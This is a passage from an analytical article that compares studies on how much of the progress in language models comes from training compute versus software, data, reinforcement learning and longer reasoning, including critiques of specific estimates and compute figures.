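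### Why the two main results are compatible

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the transformer, and Patel and Han attribute most of it to data. They were measuring different things:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2023 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Oldest design | LSTM | GPT-2, already a transformer |
| Data | The same for every model | A different dataset for each year |
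| Measure | Loss on a fixed text | Scores on ten benchmarks |
| Compute | Small runs, extended to 1.3e22 FLOP | Up to 1e19 FLOP |

Patel and Han's experiment excludes both changes that dominate the other study's results. Their oldest recipe already used a transformer, and they searched for the best model size in every case, which removes any gain from Chinchilla's correction. Gundlach and colleagues never changed the data, so they couldn't have found a large gain from it.

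The studies overlap only on improvements to the transformer after its invention, where they roughly agree. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.33 or 2.7, depending on the method, and Patel and Han measured 3.7 with a longer list of changes. These gains are small for several years of work by a whole field, although neither study could detect gains that appear only in large models.

A better experiment would vary recipe, data and compute together, with a much wider range of compute. It could use only the recipes and datasets of 2019 and 2025, which make four combinations, and add an LSTM to test the largest claimed gain. Researchers would have to tune each combination separately, repeat the runs, and measure both loss on a shared text and scores on varied tasks, including programming. They would also need to limit the supply of text in some runs to find when strict filtering stops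 being worthwhile.

Li and colleagues' largest standard run took about 7,300 hours on one H100 chip. Before any tuning, running four combinations three times each at that scale would take about 88,000 chip-hours, or roughly a week on 500 chips. A large AI company could easily pay for this, but a university group would struggle to. Each run would still use less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2024.

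## Statistical studies of released models

Ablations measure how much a change in training improves performance, but mostly in small models, because the largest models cost far too much to retrain with older methods. Researchers outside AI companies therefore collect the release dates, benchmark scores and estimated training compute of existing models. They use this data to calculate how fast the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen.

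### Two methods

The simpler method tracks the least compute that reaches a fixed score. Suppose the first model to score 50 on some benchmark used 1e25 FLOP. A year later another model scores 50 with 1e24 FLOP, and a year after that a third does so with 1e23. The compute needed fell tenfold each year, which is the rate of software progress at this score. Researchers repeat the calculation for other scores and average the results.

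For any given score, only a few models set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, so each trend line runs through a handful of points. The choice of score also affects the results. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that, in image recognition, choosing a score that is harder to reach makes algorithms look more important.

The other method is a regression, which fits one formula to all the models at once. A simple version is

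score = a + k × log10(C) + g × years

If ten times more compute adds k points to a score, and a year of better software adds g points at constant compute, then the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year. When k is 10 and g is 5, the factor is about 3.2.

Regressions use far more of the data, but compute and release dates rise together, which makes k and g hard to estimate separately. Suppose the leading models gain 12 points a year while their compute grows 5-fold. Values of 10 for k and 5 for g fit these figures, but so do values of 5 and 8.5, which imply that software improves 50-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. Only models that depart from the trend, such as small models released late, can show which values are right. But many of those models learned from larger ones, so their own training compute understates the total compute needed to make them.

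### Five studies and their results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a constant exponential rate, then estimated that rate from published results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead combines many benchmarks into one capability score and relates that score to compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method to combine benchmarks.

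The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least compute needed to reach various scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on scores from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The economist Ali Merali, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured usefulness instead of benchmark scores by testing how quickly people finished professional tasks with different models.

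| Study | Data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | Chinchilla formula with a time trend | Software progress of 3-fold a year |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models and 38 benchmarks, mainly from 2023 on | Effect of compute estimated within model families, then applied to leading models | 6-fold a year |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Least compute at 12 scores | 16-fold or 57-fold a year, depending on the average |
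| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 | Regression on compute, period and developer | Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier; shared software progress of 7.5-fold over the whole period |
| Merali | 13 models and over 500 professionals | Randomised experiment, then regressions on date and compute | 56% of the time saved came from compute and 44% from everything else |

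### How fast software improved

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3-fold a year became the standard figure. Their total of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.5-fold a year. Exactly 3-fold a year would give 177,000-fold over those 11 years, because small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences in the total. They also used Shapley values to divide the credit, and found that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms.

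Other estimates seem to give the figure only weak support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year and a result of about 3-fold from a study of falling prices. The price study measured the cost of using models, not the compute needed to train them. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

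The *Rosetta Stone* paper addresses the problem of separating k from g. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences between them show the effect of compute with the software held fixed. The team found enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On the paper's scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about one unit.

| Family | Capability added by ten times more compute | Implied software progress per year (95% interval) |
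|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

If compute helps less, software must account for more of the improvement, so the low figure for Llama 3.1 produces a much higher estimate. The team could not explain why that family was different. The central estimate of 6-fold comes from averaging the effect of compute across all three families.

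Different methods gave quite different estimates for the same collection of models. Estimating the effect of compute from every model with compute data, instead of within families, lowered the estimate of software progress at the frontier to 2.7-fold a year. That is probably too low, because newer models have better software as well as more compute, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of better software. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. The least-compute method gave a median of 10-fold, with results for individual capability levels ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

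The paper also estimates that software alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed constant. The best models actually gained 0.55 units a year, so software would account for a little over half of their improvement. However, the estimate for software ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, which would put its share between about a fifth and nine tenths. That estimate also leaves out distilled models and those without compute data, so the two rates come from slightly different sets of models.

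### Catching up is faster than leading

Scher's much higher numbers measure something different, which he calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it, and it strongly affects how fast dangerous capabilities spread. It is less useful for predicting the best model, since a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and does not know in advance which approach will work.

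His 12 yearly rates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. He also calculated a weighted average of 57-fold, giving each score a subjective weight and leaving out the three highest scores, which had only two models each. This average depends heavily on the 30,000-fold rate, which comes from six models released between February and September 2025. Without that rate, the average falls to about 25-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold. The median therefore seems a much better summary than the 60-fold in his title.

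In the comments, a critic objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had driven the result. The critic argued that their developers had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient software, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. Scher removed both models and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median, so the critic withdrew that claim.

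The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and more test questions may have leaked into those models' training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, so they use more inference compute to get the same score. A study that counts only training compute treats the difference as software progress. Some index scores for older models were estimates of unclear origin, although starting the analysis in July 2024 hardly changed the median.

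Still, the critic agreed that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year. He predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and he considered the critic's forecast quite likely.

### Is frontier progress nearly all compute?

Mertens and colleagues' result is the strongest claim for compute in this literature. They convert each MMLU-Pro score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a gain of five points is harder near 0% or 100% than in the middle. They first adjust the scores for guessing. Their formula is

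log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term captures improvements that developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, which the paper calls the company's "secret sauce". The remainder covers everything particular to one model.

Any of these terms can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. At the same compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, which is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or about 7.5. Over the roughly 1.6 years between the two periods, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate. But the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was already 0.70 above the first, so by this measure shared progress stopped for the rest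 of the study.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and almost half depends on the individual model. At the same compute, Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 61 times as much as small developers' models, while DeepSeek's performed as if they had 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th.

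Some of that spread reflects how people make and label models. Of the 809 models, 770 come from a public leaderboard and derive from only 211 base models. Many are therefore base models with a little further training, perhaps for a purpose unrelated to MMLU-Pro. The sample therefore provides much less independent evidence about pretraining than 809 separately pretrained models would.

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5. They also compared an early model that reached a score of 15% with the smallest later one to do so:

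| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best models, compute accounts for more than the entire gain. GPT-4.5 scored well below the formula's prediction for an OpenAI model of its size, and this shortfall offsets the improvements in software. The 80–90% range comes from a related calculation, in which compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

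For the small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, so software accounts for all of the improvement. The 50-fold figure overstates the saving, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and the figure for its training compute appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

The frontier result also depends on doubtful compute figures. OpenAI has never said how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so Mertens and colleagues took an estimate of about 4e27 FLOP from a website. A commenter on Scher's post estimates about 2e26, a twentieth as much. With that figure and the same formula, compute would contribute 1.9 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest cause, explaining about three quarters of the gain, but GPT-4.5 would no longer look especially inefficient.

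Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from that website. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model of the last period, and they again found that compute was the main cause, contributing 1.5 to the log-odds. The published contributions add up to 1.2, but the table lists a total of 2.5, and the scores imply a total of about 1.8.

This check seems to contain a more serious error. The paper gives DeepSeek V3's training compute as about 6e25 FLOP, but Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model built on V3, at 3.8e24. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the higher figure is about what the 6 × N × D rule gives if N counts all its parameters instead of only those used for each token. With Epoch's figure, compute would contribute only about 0.5 to the log-odds, less than a third of the improvement. The same mistake would explain why DeepSeek,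 which others regard as unusually efficient, has the lowest efficiency of the ten major developers in the study.

These corrections are rough, because fixing the compute figures would also change the formula's slope. They show how much the conclusion depends on a few models whose compute outsiders have to guess. The broader finding, that software efficiency varies widely even within one company, doesn't rely on those models.

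### Why the result doesn't cover reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model gets part of its score from inference compute, which their data did not include, so comparing it with ordinary models by training compute alone would make it look more efficient than it is. When they added the ten models, compute remained the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but its share fell.

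Nearly all the best models since then have been reasoning models. Developers improved them partly through longer reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which had little influence on the models in this sample. The study therefore covers the last years in which pretraining dominated. We can't infer from it whether compute still explains 80–90% of frontier performance, or even which compute to count.

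### Time saved at work

Merali tested models in an experiment with professionals instead of on benchmarks. He randomly gave consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models, or no model, and paid them by the task, with a bonus for good work. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. People with a model one year newer finished about 8% faster.

To estimate how much of the gain came from compute, he ran a separate regression on training compute, in which ten times more compute reduced the time by about 6%. Because compute grew about 6-fold a year, it accounts for 58% of the gain according to the paper's discussion, or 56% according to its abstract. The rest would be equivalent to software progress of about 3.8-fold a year.

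The effect of compute was not close to statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). The margin of error is roughly twice the size of the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Larger models were often newer too, so a regression on compute alone counts any gains from better software as gains from compute, which probably makes 58% too high. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it determined only which person got which model.

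The experiment also found that when models did analytical and writing tasks alone, ten times more compute raised their grades by half a point out of seven. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, their grades stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they used, a limit that benchmarks would not show. The best models scored higher than that alone, so some users were making good drafts worse. Measures of people's productivity may therefore never reflect part of what a better model can do.

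### Better developers and different amounts of compute

Most regressions assume that every developer has equally good software in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

If the developers with the best software also use the most compute or data, their models score higher for both reasons. The regression contains no measure of differences in software within a year, so it attributes the whole gain to compute. The estimate for compute is then too high and the estimate for software progress too low. This could easily happen, since companies that can afford the largest training runs can also hire the best researchers.

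Developers with much better software may instead use less compute, because they are already ahead of their rivals and see no reason to pay for larger training runs. The regression would then underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate software progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases for data, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of software progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers differ, but the bias is large enough to matter.

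He also tried to work out which case applies. In controlled experiments with a fixed recipe, the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' regression on released models gave only about 0.04. Because the rate of software progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

Such a correction would divide the logarithm of annual software progress by nine, reducing a total of 3-fold a year to about 1.13-fold. That seems too drastic. Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, which had no such selection problem, gave 1.57-fold. Whitfill calls his factor a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

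Some of the newer studies partly avoid the problem. Comparing models within a Llama family removes differences between developers, but leaves only 12 models to study. Mertens and colleagues' developer terms remove any advantage that a company keeps throughout the period, but not one that it gains during the period. A full solution would need something that changed developers' compute without affecting their software, such as an unexpected chip shortage that hit only some companies.

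### Post-training and benchmark targeting

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Ho and colleagues considered only pretraining, so they missed any improvement that came later. Studies of recent benchmark scores include that improvement but usually omit some of the compute that produced it. Gains from the omitted compute then look like better software, as they do with distillation.

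Benchmark targeting could also inflate every estimate. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tests for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which a major AI company had published a result with those on which none had, assuming that companies optimise only for benchmarks they report. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier.

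The difference was not statistically significant, so targeting doesn't seem to explain most of the measured progress. But the test can't detect preparation that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks but doesn't help with real work. Both groups consist mostly of questions with clear answers, and developers can train for that kind of question without targeting a particular benchmark.

Both methods also usually assume that better software saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which the ablations give good reason to doubt. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the benefit of compute had grown over time. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as expected if newer software gains more from scale, but the uncertainty was so large that the rise could easily be due to chance.

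### The share depends on one uncertain number

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed the estimates and found that their intervals together range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He still thinks software improves several-fold a year, because quite different methods support that conclusion. One method compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute but scored far lower on MMLU, and implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year.

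An efficiency gain of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. At that rate, DeepSeek V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes to the network and training algorithm could explain so much, so he gives weight to better data and scale-dependence.

The choice of rate decides whether compute or software looks like the main cause of progress. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and software improves s-fold, effective compute grows 5 × s-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of that growth is

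log(5) / (log(5) + log(s))

| Software progress per year | Source of the rate | Growth in effective compute per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's experiment | 7.9-fold | 78% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 30-fold | 47% |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 50-fold | 41% |

The shares are equal when software improves 5-fold a year. That value lies well inside the intervals around the last three estimates, so we can't determine from these studies which input contributed more. Across Ho's interval alone, compute's share ranges from 29% to 70%. Scher's median of 16-fold would put compute's share at 37%, but it measures catch-up progress, which is the wrong rate to use for the best models.

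Much of the gap between Mertens and colleagues' 80–90% share for compute and most of the table comes from the two models they compared. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At 5-fold a year, the largest training runs would have grown only 13-fold in that time. The comparison starts with a fairly modest open model, although GPT-4 had come out four months earlier, and ends with one of the most expensive models anyone had trained. With 13-fold growth in compute and the paper's own estimate of 7.5-fold for shared software progress, compute's share would be 56%.

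## Evidence from deployed systems: reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and model comparisons

Until 2024, outsiders who knew how much compute a leading model had used in pretraining could roughly guess how capable it was. Estimates of training compute and ECI scores from Epoch AI show how badly this now works:

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 126 |
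| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3e25 FLOP | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 FLOP | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 FLOP | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24 FLOP | 148 |

Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The figure for GPT-4.5, ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, comes from tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

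Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. Almost three years of improvements in software and data explain part of that gap. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart, and Claude scored 4 points higher with about a sixth of the compute. The two companies used different software and data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unlike GPT-4.5, could reason at length before answering.

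### Two more ways to use compute

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses compute during training, while longer reasoning uses it later, each time somebody asks the model a question. A production function for today's models therefore needs at least these inputs:

capability = F(pretraining compute, reinforcement learning compute, inference compute per task, data, algorithms)

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning compute depend on one another. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the pretrained model sometimes produces, and a model gains little from 30,000 tokens of reasoning unless training has taught it to use them. So how much of the improvement we attribute to each depends on the order in which we count them, as it does for compute and algorithms.

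DeepSeek's releases come close to a controlled comparison. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is more than non-reasoning models typically make in a year. The gap is similar between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025. The one that reasons at length scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0.

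The models in each pair shared a base model, so pretraining compute can't explain the difference in their scores. But R1 had further training and wrote much longer answers, and the scores don't separate these effects. V3 had also learned partly from outputs from an earlier version of R1, so it was not a clean baseline.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

The first reasoning models needed little extra training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

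Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict what such increases would achieve. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set many times, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

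C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R0 is the initial success rate. A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two training recipes both start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 4,000 chip-hours to reach half of its gain.

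| Chip-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer who compared them at 1,000 chip-hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues saw this with real recipes. Small batches of problems did better at first but levelled off lower, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. They list this among their main findings under the heading "Embracing the Bitter Lesson".

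ScaleRL is a reinforcement learning recipe that combines the best of the training choices tested. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest ScaleRL run closely predicted its performance at 100,000. Developers can therefore plan at least some reinforcement learning in advance, as they do pretraining.

The ceiling is harder to reconcile with Sutton's claim that learning seems to scale arbitrarily. In one comparison, ScaleRL levelled off at a success rate of 61%, and more compute would not have raised it much. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer, however, raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger mixture-of-experts model also had a much higher ceiling, and it needed only a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute to overtake it. So reinforcement learning seems to be a poor substitute for pretraining and to work best as an addition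 to it.

The formula applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues tested the model mainly on the kinds of problems it had practised on, and they leave for future work a law that also covers pretraining compute, model size and the amount of practice material. Nobody can yet use their curves to decide how a leading company should divide its compute.

### What reasoning was worth

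Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, measures the benefit of reasoning as a "compute-equivalent gain", or how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. To estimate this for o1, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 matched the score they would expect from its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, with about nine times more pretraining compute. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold.

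The real increase in training compute was probably under 20%, so in the production function the gain counts as a very large algorithmic improvement. But part of it comes from extra inference compute. Ho and Berg could test the same Claude model with and without extended reasoning, and they credited roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain was 10-fold, each contributed a factor of about 3.

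The philosopher Toby Ord compared the same Claude models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concluded that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg's method attributes any benefit from the extra tokens to training, whereas Ord compared the models at the same number of tokens and found the older one only slightly worse. His comparison isolates the effect of training better, but the reasoning model could use about 30 times as many tokens productively only because of that training.

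Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. But Anthropic has described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when not reasoning at length, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may include other improvements.

### Ord's argument that the gains are expensive

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They plot o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, against inference compute and reinforcement learning compute on a logarithmic scale. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute.

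Later releases roughly fit the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times more compute for reinforcement learning in o3 than in o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor, but Ord had to assume that OpenAI had again used ten times more compute for reinforcement learning.

These increases were worthwhile because they started from almost nothing. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pretraining compute:

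| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | × 9.2 |

The first step adds 9% to the training compute, and by Ord's estimate it gives the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer. Two steps later, the same benefit requires 5.5 times as much training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord expected other companies to reach it soon and concluded that the gains reinforcement learning could deliver with little extra compute were nearly exhausted.

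Longer reasoning would then be the main way left to turn compute into better results. But a developer pays for training once and for inference every time the model is used. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run for each customer, so having more customers doesn't spread that cost.

Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites two estimates, one based on board games, that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need a millionfold increase. By this estimate, tripling reinforcement learning compute is worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Two months earlier, Epoch researchers had written that tripling post-training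 compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's figure combines several rough estimates, and Epoch's describes the early stage, when post-training used little compute, so neither reliably predicts future gains.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but disputes how long the added expense lasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only roughly 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Epoch thinks the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000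 today would cost $500 in two years.

That only partly answers Ord. Falling costs help people who want last year's capability, but a company that wants the best available result still has to pay for long reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models. Prices could also rise for a time. Epoch AI warns in *Is a compute crunch coming* that a shortage of inference compute would make the best models more expensive to use.

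*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the cost of running a model should be compared with the price of human work on the same task. A model uses more tokens on a two-day task than on a ten-minute one, but a person would also take longer and cost more. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If that is right, most of the recent gain in time horizons did not come from spending more on the same task.

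Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read it from a few points on graphs that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, and the figure describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025. In much smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's success rate rose more than twice as steeply with compute as an older method's. A company that spent very little on reinforcement learning also had little reason to make it efficient. It seems reasonable to accept Ord's qualitative claim that inference yielded larger gains than reinforcement learning in those models, without treating the exact ratio as a general law.

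### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch's illustration, which uses round numbers, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new post-training techniques could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

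OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments, and enough good practice tasks, and was under competitive pressure to release something. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You as saying that OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

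GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for its compute, based on a trend tmychow fitted to Meta's eight Llama 3 models. Those models came out within eight months of one another, so they probably had similar software. Some people took GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception as proof that pretraining had stopped working, but this comparison doesn't support that. More pretraining still helped, though OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

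Several other things changed between the two models. GPT-5 came out about five months later, probably with better data and training methods, and Epoch tested it at a high reasoning effort setting. "Training compute" also covers only the final run, while OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also excludes the compute behind any larger model that may have written some of GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 therefore shows that a company can make a better model with a smaller final run, but not that it could have done so with less compute overall.

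Outsiders know even less about the models of 2026. Epoch AI's May 2026 dataset includes a compute estimate for Kimi K2.5, whose developer released its parameters, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch had predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large a share of the total to grow on its own. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction without published figures.

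### The acceleration after 2024

If reasoning opened up efficient new ways to use compute, progress should have sped up when it arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth in the ECI at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each by how well it predicted later models' results. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

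The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. The lack of acceleration may be because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on that kind of task. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

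Even on the other three measures, the cause is uncertain, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of reasoning within a few months of one another. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a fitted break in METR's trend falls in February or March 2024, half a year before OpenAI released o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster line. Epoch dates the change to October 2024 instead. There are too few models near the break to tell which date is right, so reasoning is a plausible main cause but may not be the only one.

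*METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that if longer reasoning drove the recent gains, progress should slow towards its earlier rate once extending inference further becomes too expensive.

### Why open-weight models stay close behind

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A later model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, fits this pattern. It scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, a level that closed models had first passed in March with GPT-5.4 Pro.

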